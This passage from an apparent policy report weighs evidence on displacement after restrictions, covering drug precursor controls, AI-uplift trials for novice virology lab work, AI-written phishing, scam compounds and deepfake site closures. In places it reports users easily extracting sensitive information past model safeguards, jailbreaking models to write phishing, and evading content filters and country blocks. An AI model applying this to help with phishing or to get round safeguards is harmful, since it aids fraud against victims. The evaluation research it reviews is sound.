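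According to Soliman, a crackdown affects two groups differently. People who already depend on the drug may switch to something worse, while others never start because no doctor gives them a first supply. The benefit to the second group can outweigh the harm to the first. The new OxyContin pill probably did much less to prevent new use, since doctors could keep prescribing it to new patients. The measured effect also depends on how long researchers count deaths. Existing users can switch within weeks, as the timing of the heroin deaths shows, but the benefit of fewer new users builds up over years.

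This case also helps explain the lack of switching to other drugs in 1995. Heroin is a close substitute for a prescription opioid because it relieves the same dependence, and it was cheap. Cocaine and heroin do not seem to have been close substitutes for methamphetamine, and the shortage may not have lasted long enough for many users to change their habits.

### Suppliers today

Suppliers are still adapting. *Methamphetamine precursors and laboratories*, part of the UN Office on Drugs and Crime's (UNODC) 2026 World Drug Report, states that global methamphetamine seizures tripled between 2014 and 2024, while the amount of precursors that authorities intercepted fell by 85% and the number of laboratories they dismantled fell by 94%. UNODC attributes these declines to larger production sites, relocation to countries with weaker controls, and a narrower definition of a laboratory.

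Methamphetamine producers also change ingredients when the rules change. From 2014 to 2021 they relied increasingly on one group of precursors. As some of these came under international control, producers in some countries seem to have returned after 2022 to the group they had used before. By 2024 that older group made up about two-thirds of all methamphetamine precursors seized. When a newer option becomes harder to use, suppliers can return to an older one instead of inventing something new.

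UNODC figures on the falling number of US laboratories and the origin of seized drugs indicate that drug manufacture in North America has moved from the US to Mexico over two decades. This continues the shift that Freylejer and Orr measured after the state laws.

Fentanyl now causes far more deaths than methamphetamine did in 1995, but almost no research evaluates controls on its precursors. Giommoni and colleagues found no study of such controls that met their standard, and the most recent intervention in their review dates from 2010. Since then, producers have begun using chemicals designed to fall outside the controlled lists, and others one step further back in the supply chain. NSDPI's *Precursors, Ports, and Pills Inside the China-Mexico-U.S. Fentanyl Supply Chain* (2026), from the University of Virginia, concludes that Mexico's controls and checks at ports can reduce the flow, but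 that the risk of displacement remains high.

### Explosives

Governments also restrict chemicals that people could use to make bombs. The European Union, for example, limits sales of some of them to the public and requires sellers to report suspicious purchases. There is very little evidence on whether such rules reduce attacks. Giommoni and colleagues' 26 studies cover only drugs, and Public Safety Canada found almost no high-quality evaluations of counter-terrorism measures.

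The drug results are hard to apply to attacks. A drug producer buys chemicals repeatedly, has money to spend on new sources, and can learn from other producers. Someone planning a single attack may have none of these advantages, so retail controls could stop attackers even if they would never stop drug producers. But an attacker needs to succeed only once and can choose another weapon, as hijackers did after airports installed metal detectors.

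Researchers also have much less to measure, with no street price or steady stream of hospital admissions to follow. Reports of suspicious purchases show that sellers are following the rules, but not how many attacks the rules prevented. If a new rule cut a country's bombings from two a year to one, records would show ten bombings in the five years before the rule and five in the five years after. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about three times in ten.

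## Weapons: randomised trials of AI help against internet search

Attacks with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons are even rarer than bombings, so researchers can't judge a restriction by counting attacks before and after it. Instead, they test whether AI makes people better at a task that resembles part of making a weapon. They give one group of volunteers an AI model and the internet, give another group the internet alone, and compare how well the groups do.

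The internet-only group represents the older method, because people who lose an AI tool can still search the web, read papers and watch videos. If web search is their best alternative, the difference between the groups' results estimates marginal uplift. It also estimates how much ability a perfect restriction would remove, which is one component of r in the formula. Because researchers assign the AI at random, the groups should otherwise be alike, which could not be assumed in the comparisons of states with different gun laws.

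In early trials, participants wrote plans. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes two of these trials. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 100 participants and found at most a mild, statistically insignificant gain in accuracy over internet access. RAND had teams plan biological attacks with or without AI and found no significant difference in how viable the plans were.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

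A written plan doesn't show whether its author could carry it out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of hands-on work. Active Site, a research nonprofit, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals but no instructions. The five tasks together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that cannot reproduce on its own.

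The internet group of 76 people could use search engines, videos and online textbooks, but filters blocked chatbots and AI search summaries. The AI group of 77 could use the same resources plus the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, which screen conversations for dangerous content. The trial therefore compared the older method with AI under fewer restrictions than the public normally faces. The scientists who assessed the work did not know which group it came from.

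Hong and colleagues' preregistered main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, meaning that if AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur by chance about three times in four.

The results for single tasks look better for AI. The success rates in the table come from Active Site's summary of the trial, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

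| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

None of these differences is statistically significant, though the one for growing cells comes close (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of the AI group and 62.5% of the internet group succeeded at growing cells, a significant difference (P = 0.025). But people who stay to the end are a selected group, and a study that tests many outcomes will sometimes find a significant difference by chance.

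Hong and colleagues also split the four main tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the same people attempted every step and nobody could reach a late step without passing the earlier ones. A modest lead at the start of a task would therefore carry through the rest. A model that allowed for the order of the steps estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

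Because success rates were low, Hong and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model, which starts from a range of plausible effects and narrows it using the data. It pooled all five tasks, so tasks where many people succeeded helped to estimate the effect where few did. For a typical task of this kind, it estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of any benefit. For the three core tasks together, the raw ratio was 0.79, but the model's estimate was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) because it also took into account the AI group's better results elsewhere. They chose this analysis after seeing the low success rates, so it is weaker evidence than the registered comparison.

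The trial is good evidence against a very large effect, but not against a moderate one. Its planners expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At the rates that actually occurred, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Earlier hands-on studies were very small or short. In a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, about ten employees with no laboratory experience tried a simpler procedure, some with an AI reasoning model and some with only the internet. A pilot that small is mainly useful for checking whether a larger study is practical. For example, if four of five people succeeded with AI and two of five without it, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in AI's favour about one time in four.

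### Tasks on a computer

AI helps novices a great deal with biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems from eight sets, some multiple-choice and some that needed programming, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet, with a margin of error from 2.63 to 6.87. They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

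The figure of 4.16 may be a ratio of odds rather than a fourfold increase in correct answers. Zhang and colleagues describe a roughly fourfold improvement on one set as the most extreme case, and an average can't be higher than the most extreme case. A ratio of odds would be consistent with that description. It would mean that a novice who would get 10% of the answers right alone would get about 32% with AI, and one who would get 30% right would get about 64%. On either reading the gain is large, and the range of uncertainty is well above 1.

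The study has weaknesses that the laboratory trial avoided. Ten people without a science background did all the written and multiple-choice work, alternating between AI and the internet from one task to the next. Another 47 people with technical training did the programming tasks, usually one each. Some participants had experience testing AI models, which could make them better at using AI than most novices. Participants also knew which condition they were in, so they could have tried harder with AI or secretly used it on the internet-only tasks. But Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the key scientific paper for one of the hardest tasks, which probably narrowed the gap between AI and internet search on that task.

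The models in this study had their usual safeguards, but 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from them. For these participants, at least, the refusals built into 2025 models were a weak restriction.

AI companies have run similar tests on their own models. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic found notable gains among novices who used its Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 models to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. The results contributed to its decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. But earlier trials of this kind were very small, some with eight to ten participants.

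### Why laboratory work might differ

In the computer-based tasks, the model's answer is often the finished product. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone frequently did better than novices using them, so novices would often have done better by copying the model's answer. In a laboratory, someone still has to carry out the steps by hand and judge by eye whether the work is going well. Both groups in Active Site's trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show a technique that text can only describe.

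Success in the laboratory also depends on completing a series of steps. An early mistake may set a person back a week and keep them from finishing, whereas a wrong answer on a test loses only one mark. An improvement in each step can therefore be hard to see in the number of people who finish, especially when only about 6% do.

Another explanation is that the AI gave bad advice and novices could not recognise it. People in the AI group found it less useful in week eight than in week two, while people in the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. Those who used AI more did no better at growing cells, and 40% never uploaded a photograph of their work for the AI to examine.

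*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later analysis of the conversations, supports this explanation. It examined the DNA task, in which people had to choose materials and a method on a computer before doing the hands-on work. The trial originally counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, and 12 completed the task, a success rate of 21% for the hands-on part. But many of the 56 had asked for several materials, only some of them right, and then used the wrong ones. Laboratory notebooks suggest that only 29 people began the hands-on work with a choice that could have worked, which would raise the success rate to 41%.

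Lack of manual skill was therefore a smaller barrier in this task than it had seemed. But 41% may be too high for novices in general, since people who choose correctly may also be more capable in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues, of RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, so a trial with newer models could find a larger uplift.

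Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further, arguing that biosecurity professionals rely too heavily on attackers' lack of laboratory experience. The three also work at SecureBio, as did several of Zhang's co-authors, so the views are not fully independent. Evidence from professional science suggests otherwise. Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI heavily but it helps them less in the laboratory.

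### What forecasters expected

Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the predictions of 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. The table gives the median forecasts of how many people would complete the core tasks. The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups.

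| Who | Internet only | AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Virologists' forecasts were furthest from the actual success rates. However, they expected AI to raise success by only a third, which is close to the ratio of 1.32 in Hong and colleagues' Bayesian estimate, while superforecasters expected it to double success. Virologists seem to have misjudged how hard the work is for beginners more than they misjudged the effect of AI. This interpretation is tentative because the groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

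The institute also asked the forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate was 0.3%. Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%.

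Forecasters expected risk to rise less steeply than novices' skills. When they imagined a repeat trial in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, a fivefold uplift, their median estimate of the risk roughly doubled, to 0.7%. One likely reason is that much of the risk they had in mind, such as laboratory accidents, doesn't depend on novices.

They also doubted that such a result would come soon. Their median forecast for the AI group was 7% if someone repeated the trial in 2026 and 11% if they did so in 2030. Forecasters had overestimated AI the first time and may have overcorrected, particularly if Rodriguez and colleagues are right about newer models.

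### Trials published since mid-2026

The largest of the newer studies again used written plans. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested an unreleased Amazon model with 527 people who had only basic scientific training. Each participant worked on either chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Some people planned with only a search engine, and some had the model from the start. A third group planned with the search engine on one day and revised the plan with the model on another. Experts then scored the plans without knowing which ones had AI help.

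Amazon decided in advance that uplift would count as "material" only if a score rose by a statistically significant amount and by at least a tenth of its scale, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this test. With around 45 people in each group and a correction for making many comparisons, the test would miss smaller gains, so the model may still have helped in the other three areas. In at least one area, the model significantly improved plans in one comparison and made them significantly worse in the other. Nobody carried out the plans, so the scores are experts' opinions about what would have worked.

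Amazon then trained the model further on examples of the help it should refuse and updated its content filter. In a repeat test, the model no longer passed the thresholds. This is direct evidence that a restriction can remove one model's measured uplift, at least for people who have no other model to use.

It is much harder to restrict an open-weight model such as Beam. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam with 12 other open models on biology questions, not with people searching the internet. Beam scored highest on questions about dangerous human pathogens, but only one percentage point separated the top five models. This suggests that withholding Beam alone would make little difference to people who could download one of the others. Beam also scored above the expert reference on all four biology knowledge tests in the report, but the report warns that such scores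 do not establish whether a model improves anyone's laboratory work.

The best evidence on hands-on uplift therefore still comes from models released in 2025. METR, an AI evaluation group that employs one of the senior authors of Active Site's trial, says four frontier models came out while the trial was running. It puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million and proposes running one every six months. METR argues that the delay in getting results may be tolerable for a hosted model, since the company can tighten its safeguards if a trial finds a problem. A company cannot take back an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

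### What the trials leave out

All these trials estimate how much AI helps once someone has decided to try, so they don't measure how many people would try. A tool might make the work look manageable and so lead twice as many people to attempt it, without changing each attempt's chance of success. Successes would double, but a trial would find no uplift. In Active Site's data, a larger share of the AI group started the tasks, which is a hint of this effect. But these were paid volunteers doing legal work in a supervised laboratory, and nobody knows whether people with violent plans would react the same way.

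Participants in the trials also didn't have to arrange much of what a real attacker would. Active Site supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, and Hong and colleagues left out the work of obtaining them. If AI can't help with that work, the trial overstates its effect on a complete attempt. If AI can help with it, or if people have longer than eight weeks to learn to use AI, the trial understates the effect. METR thinks researchers do not yet know whether the effect is overstated or understated.

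The laboratory trials did not include experts, who may gain more from AI than novices do. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that expert uplift matters more for the largest risks and will come first. Experts start much closer to success, and they can spot wrong answers and ask better questions. However, they need less help and have more alternatives when a model refuses. It is hard to test which of these effects is larger, because experts are harder to recruit than novices and there is no agreed way to score success at something new.

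The trials also don't show what a refused user does next. People in the internet group did not start the task with AI and then lose it, and the rules forbade them to look for a chatbot. Outside a trial, a refused user can get around the refusal, switch to another tool or give up. A trial could copy this by refusing some participants halfway through and letting them choose what to do next, but the published trials fixed in advance what each group could use.

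### The Las Vegas explosion

In real cases, people choose their own tools, but each case happens only once. On 1 January 2025, a vehicle exploded outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. The driver, a serving US Army soldier, died, and seven other people were injured. Police said he had used ChatGPT while planning the attack, and the sheriff called this a game-changer. OpenAI said the chatbot had given him information already public on the internet, along with warnings against harmful or illegal activity.

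OpenAI was in effect claiming that the marginal uplift was zero, because the soldier could have found the same information by searching. That may be true, but public information can still be harder to find by searching than by asking an AI. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices who had web search but no AI did far worse than those with AI. OpenAI also had an interest in playing down its product's part, and the police had only a record of what the soldier asked, which doesn't show what he would have done without the answers.

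The trials are of little help in judging this case because they tested beginners on biology or on written plans, while he was a trained soldier using ordinary materials. If the chatbot had refused, he might have run a few searches and gone ahead, made a mistake that it had helped him avoid, or lost interest.

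## Fraud: experiments, loss statistics and company reports

Fraud is much easier to measure than weapons attacks because it is so common. The FBI received more than a million complaints of internet crime in 2025. Online fraud also worked well long before generative AI, because fraudsters already had scripts, cheap labour, stolen personal data and ways to move money. Restricting AI can remove only what AI adds to these.

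### Experiments with phishing emails

In phishing, a fraudster imitates a trustworthy sender to get the recipient to click a link, give away a password or pay. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) compared four kinds of phishing email in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. They recruited 101 people, mostly through universities, and told them the study was about targeted marketing emails. They randomly assigned each person to one kind of email and recorded who clicked the link.

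| Email | Share who clicked | Estimated profit per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scam email | 12% | −$33 |
| Written by human experts | 54% | −$31 |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% | +$66 |
| Written by AI, checked by a person | 56% | +$7 |

The profit column estimates how much more than the average US wage a fraudster would earn per hour. The AI emails did as well as the experts' and more than four times as well as the ordinary scam. Each group had only about 25 people, so the margin of error for the difference between AI and experts is roughly 28 percentage points either way. The study is good evidence that AI and expert emails both beat an ordinary scam email, but it is too small to tell whether AI is somewhat better or worse than an expert.

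When Heiding and colleagues researched four people and wrote to them by hand, each email took about 34 minutes, which would cost about $19 at the average US wage. The AI did the same work for about four cents.

However, the experts in the trial wrote one email to suit everyone in their group, and it drew as many clicks as the AI's individual emails. The profit estimate still counts 30 minutes of work for every recipient. Dividing those 30 minutes among 25 recipients turns the experts' loss of $31 an hour into a gain of about $52, not far below the AI's $66. Most of AI's estimated advantage therefore depends on the assumption that a fraudster working by hand writes to one person at a time.

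Heiding and colleagues expect a shared email to work less well on a larger, more varied audience. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. If they are right, AI helps much more when the targets have little in common than when one message suits the whole group.

The estimate also depends on how often a click leads to a payment, which the experiment did not measure. Heiding and colleagues took a rate of 2.35% from legitimate online marketing. At their lowest rate, 0.6%, even fully automated phishing earns less than the average US wage. They also left out the time it takes to turn a click into money, which they acknowledge makes every method look more profitable than it is.

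Newer experiments are less useful for measuring marginal uplift because they lack a suitable comparison. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California, and 12 of them (11%) clicked. No group received emails written by people, so the result shows that AI-written phishing can deceive older people, but not that it deceives more of them than phishing written by people.

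In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), readers found AI-written targeted emails more realistic and less suspicious than real phishing emails from an industry archive. AI emails that fitted their readers better aroused less suspicion. But the archived emails were presumably not aimed at the people who read them in the study, so the targeting, rather than AI, may explain the difference. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) describes earlier findings on the persuasiveness of AI phishing as mixed. It asked people whether they would open a link in an imagined situation, and they may act differently with a real email.

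AI seems to help beginners more. In *Jailbreaking Generative AI* (2025), a trial with 30 novices, those who used AI completed five times as many phishing tasks as those who had only the internet, in less than half the time. Novices also made large gains on biology tasks at a computer. This help matters for people who could not otherwise commit fraud, but professional gangs already have people who can write the messages.

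### Scam workers and AI

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how such gangs use AI. It examines romance-baiting, in which scammers befriend or court people by text message for weeks and then persuade them to put money into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Organised gangs run many of these scams from compounds in Southeast Asia. Between 2022 and 2025, the researchers interviewed 145 insiders, most of them low-level workers whom the gangs had trafficked.

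In one operation of about 300 people, 87% of the staff spent their time finding victims and gaining their trust, mostly by following scripts. The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 people they interviewed from then on said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. They used it to improve their writing, translate messages and draft replies. Some gangs were testing more automation, but nobody reported that AI was running the whole trust-building stage. The main obstacle was that trafficked workers were still cheaper than AI.

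Gressel and colleagues also tested whether AI could do the work. For a week, 22 volunteers messaged two partners they believed were human, one of whom was an AI. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Ten people (46%) did so for the AI and four (18%) for the human. The volunteers also reported trusting the AI more.

The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, and Gressel and colleagues expect real scammers to do better. The AI and human partners also recommended different apps. The trial is fairly good evidence that AI can win people's trust over a week of messages, but weak evidence that it does so better than an experienced scammer.

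If AI mainly makes existing workers more productive, the effect of a restriction depends on whether gangs can get more workers. Suppose AI lets each worker deal with 25% more victims. A perfect restriction would cut the number of victims by 20% if the workforce stayed the same. If the gang recruited 25% more people, the number of victims would not fall, and more people would be working under coercion. This would be malign displacement even though fraud losses had not risen.

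Restricting older methods can also shift fraud towards AI. Gressel and colleagues expect police raids on compounds to push gangs towards AI, which needs no buildings or dormitories.

Refusals may be a weak restriction here. The researchers ran scam conversations through three widely used content filters, and none flagged them. A message asking about someone's day looks harmless by itself, and the harm becomes clear only over weeks. Thirty of the 34 insiders said workers hid their location when they connected to ChatGPT, so blocking certain countries would probably not stop these gangs either.

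### What the loss statistics count

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) is the first to have a separate section on AI. The bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with reported losses of $20.9 billion. The 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI made up about 2% of the total and 4% of the losses, or $893 million.

| Type of crime | All reported losses | Losses in AI-related complaints | AI-related share |
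|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical or customer support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and other confidence scams | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Fake employment | $363 million | $13 million | 3.5% |
| Phishing | $216 million | $10 million | 4.8% |
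| All internet crime | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

(In business email compromise, a fraudster poses as a manager or supplier to get a company to send money.)

These shares depend on what victims noticed and chose to mention. A victim may recognise a fake celebrity video, but a fluent email looks the same whether a person or a model wrote it. Only 626 of 23,159 complaints about romance and other confidence scams (2.7%) mentioned AI, although every insider Gressel and colleagues asked from late 2024 on said they used it daily. The insiders came from particular compounds, so the two groups are not directly comparable, but the gap is so wide that the complaints probably miss most of the AI use in these scams.

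SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), a news report on the figures, treats the $893 million as a minimum, which is probably right for fraud in which criminals used AI at some point. The FBI also suggests that many victims do not realise AI was involved, citing the gap between the $632 million and all losses to investment fraud. But the gap would also exist if most investment fraud did not use AI, so it can't show which explanation is right.

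For restrictions, the more important problem is that the figure doesn't estimate how much harm AI added. If a scammer uses AI to correct the grammar of a message that would have worked anyway, the whole loss counts as AI-related. Fraud involving AI could therefore total far more than $893 million even if AI caused far less than that.

Total losses don't show a clear effect of AI either. Reported losses doubled from $10.3 billion in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, to $20.9 billion in 2025. But they had already grown by 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022, and growth since then has been slower, at 21%, 33% and 26% a year. Losses might have levelled off without AI, though.

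Phishing complaints have fallen, although phishing is the crime that AI writing tools should help most directly. CU Times' *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025* (2026) gives nearly 300,000 complaints for 2023 and about 193,000 for 2024, and the FBI counted 191,561 in 2025. Complaints could fall without a drop in phishing if people recognise fewer of the messages or stop reporting them.

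*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) cites an industry group's count of phishing attacks, which rose gradually until March 2023, dropped suddenly, and then stayed roughly stable. The group attributed the drop to the closure of Freenom, a provider of free website addresses. Lukošiūtė and Swanda, who work at Cisco, infer that writing emails is probably not what limits phishing. If it were, AI should have caused a jump in attacks, and the loss of free addresses should have mattered less.

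Lukošiūtė and Swanda also cite Cormac Herley's argument that some scammers make their emails obviously suspicious on purpose, so that only the most trusting people reply. Such scammers would gain little from more convincing text. But Lukošiūtė and Swanda's evidence stops in 2024, and they accept that AI use may simply be spreading slowly.

### What AI companies see

AI companies can see the requests made to their models, which victims never see. Heiding and Lermen report that by late 2025 OpenAI said it had disrupted more than forty malicious networks that used its models, and that Anthropic had described similar interventions. According to Lukošiūtė and Swanda, reports by OpenAI and Google describe people using chatbots for phishing, research on victims, technical questions, debugging and simple programming. These are steps in existing crimes, like the translation and drafting in the scam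 compounds.

The company reports can't measure displacement, because a provider sees only its own users. When it closes a gang's accounts, it can't see whether the gang has moved to a competitor, downloaded an open-weight model or gone back to scripts. It may also fail to recognise a gang that returns under new names.

The number of networks a company disrupts is also hard to interpret. It could rise because criminals are using the product more or because the company is getting better at finding them. Since these reports describe accounts the company caught, they probably overrepresent careless users.

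Staff who deal with online abuse see more of the whole picture, but they offer judgements rather than measurements. Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues (2026) held workshops with 43 experts in five fields, including scams, for *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders*. The experts thought that generative AI greatly increased the scale and speed of attacks and would also help defenders. The study, led by Google researchers, did not try to estimate how many attacks would have happened without generative AI.

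### Police takedowns of attack-for-hire services

No study has yet measured what fraudsters do after losing access to an AI tool. The closest measured case in online crime involves DDoS-for-hire services. These websites sell attacks that flood a target, such as a game server or a school's network, with enough traffic to knock it offline. Subscriptions start at a few dollars a month, and customers need little technical skill.

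*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) followed two waves of police action. On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized the web addresses of 48 of the largest services, about half of those then operating. Of these, 25 came back under new addresses, half of them within 19 hours, and the other 23 did not return. On 5 May 2023 police seized 11 services, nine of which they had seized in the first wave. All 11 returned, typically in under two days.

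The researchers used interrupted time series to estimate the effect on the number of attacks. The table gives their results, converted to incidence rate ratios, with 95% margins of error in brackets. The first two sources are networks of decoy machines that record one common type of attack. The third covers the same type of attack on a security company's customers, and the fourth consists of attack counts that the services publish on their websites.

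| Source of attack counts | After the first wave | After the second wave |
|---|---|---|
| Decoy network 1 | 0.61 (0.38 to 0.97) | 1.27 (0.73 to 2.21) |
| Decoy network 2 | 0.57 (0.37 to 0.87) | 0.67 (0.42 to 1.09) |
| Security company | 0.84 (0.74 to 0.96) | 1.03 (0.90 to 1.17) |
| Services' own counts | 0.87 (0.80 to 0.95) | 1.00 (0.91 to 1.09) |

All four sources show fewer attacks after the first wave, but the effect lasted six weeks at most. Vu and colleagues estimate the fall at 20% to 40%, so the police prevented at most about two and a half weeks' worth of attacks. Even that may be too high, because attacks often decline around Christmas. In the security company's data, the ratio for Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown, was 0.82. After the second wave, no source shows a statistically significant change, though the margins of error for the decoy networks are too wide to rule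 out a moderate fall.

Visits to the services that returned after the first wave stayed 80% to 90% below their old level even though the number of attacks recovered, so customers had evidently gone elsewhere. The two largest services, which claimed over half of all attacks, had survived both waves, and small new ones were opening. A researcher who followed only the seized websites would have concluded that the takedown was a lasting success.

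Many of the customers seem to be teenagers trying to win an online game or disrupt an exam. Choice theory predicts that such casual offenders will often give up when a crime becomes harder. But these customers could switch to a close substitute for a few dollars, so continuing took little effort. A fraudster who loses one of several similar chatbots should also find it easy to switch.

An earlier takedown had much the same result. In December 2018 police seized 15 services, and *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) found that three days later one of them had a new address, which ranked among the world's million most visited websites. The owner had registered that address six months before the seizure. Sellers who expect a restriction can prepare for it, so a study of the first restriction of its kind would miss this response.

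The takedowns led some operators to leave the business for good, and made users of a popular hacking forum more worried about arrest and less inclined to think the services were legal. Advertising may have been more cost-effective. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency paid for search advertisements warning people who looked for such services that they were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing while those on other countries kept rising. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds, but its effect disappeared soon after the advertisements ended.

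### When labour, stolen data and payment channels remain

The takedowns removed sellers but left the customers and the means of attack in place. Chips on bank cards similarly restricted only one use of stolen data. They made it much harder to copy a card for use in a shop, but did not protect purchases online or by telephone, where a buyer only has to give the card's details. Fraud moved towards those purchases, although some of the increase there would have happened without chips because online shopping was growing quickly.

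Restricting AI writing tools would take less from fraudsters than chip cards did, because their stolen data would still work for the same crime. They would need another way to write or translate messages, and the phishing experiments suggest that this would matter most for targeting many different people individually. A gang with workers, scripts and ordinary translation software would probably keep operating, but more slowly and in fewer languages. A beginner with none of these might well give up.

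Fraudsters may find payment channels harder to replace. In 2017 PayPal closed accounts linked to DDoS-for-hire services, and according to Vu and colleagues the services' revenue fell significantly. The services then switched to cryptocurrency, which is less convenient for many customers. This was also displacement, but to a worse substitute, so r was below 1.

Complaints involving cryptocurrency accounted for $11.4 billion of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025, nearly 13 times as much as AI-related complaints. About three-quarters of the AI-related losses also involved cryptocurrency. Even if the true AI figure is several times higher, making cryptocurrency payments harder would affect much of the same fraud, whether or not the scammer had used AI. But it would also inconvenience lawful users, and fraudsters could move to bank transfers or cash, as the sellers of attacks once moved away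 from PayPal.

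## Sexual deepfakes and harassment: a site closure and a feature ban

Unlike fraudsters, many people who make sexual deepfakes aren't seeking money. On some forums, users fulfil each other's requests for free, so blocking payments would stop little of this activity. Governments and companies have also closed sites and restricted tools, and figures from before and after are available for two recent cases. Activity on other forums rose when the deepfake site MrDeepfakes closed in May 2025, while the number of sexualised images from the public account of X's chatbot Grok fell when X restricted its image-making in January 2026.

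### The closure of MrDeepfakes

MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for fake pornography of real people, allowed only celebrities as targets and charged for custom work. At its peak in 2023, it had 43,000 videos of 3,800 people, according to Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*.

On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether real or AI-generated, and requires platforms to remove them on request. President Trump had already indicated he would sign it, and it became law on 19 May. On 5 May, the site MrDeepfakes shut down and announced that a "critical service provider" had cut it off permanently. Nobody has confirmed that the provider acted because of the Act.

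Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro estimated the combined effect of the vote and the closure on three other forums. Forum A's users share sexual images, and it has a section for deepfakes. Forum B is similar, but its users sort posts with tags, such as one for AI-generated images. The third is a board on a large anonymous site where people ask others to find or make sexual images. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts on that board, 86% asked for a fake sexual image of a real person.

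For each forum, they built a synthetic control from sections that don't specialise in deepfakes. The gap in any week is

gap = y − (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …)

where y is the number of new posts in the deepfake section, each x is the number in another section of the same forum, and each w is the weight given to that section. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro fitted them to the 25 or so weeks before the House vote.

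To judge whether a gap was larger than chance would produce, they repeated the calculation for each of the other sections as if the vote and the closure had affected it. For every section, they divided the average squared gap after the vote by the average squared gap before it. Forum A had 27 usable sections. If all were alike, the deepfake section would have a 1 in 27 chance of having the highest ratio, which gives a P value of 0.037.

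| Section | Average weekly gap after the vote | Rank of the ratio | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum A, deepfakes: posts | +737 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Forum A, deepfakes: new contributors | +111 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Forum B, AI-generated: posts | +103 | 1st of 51 | 0.020 |
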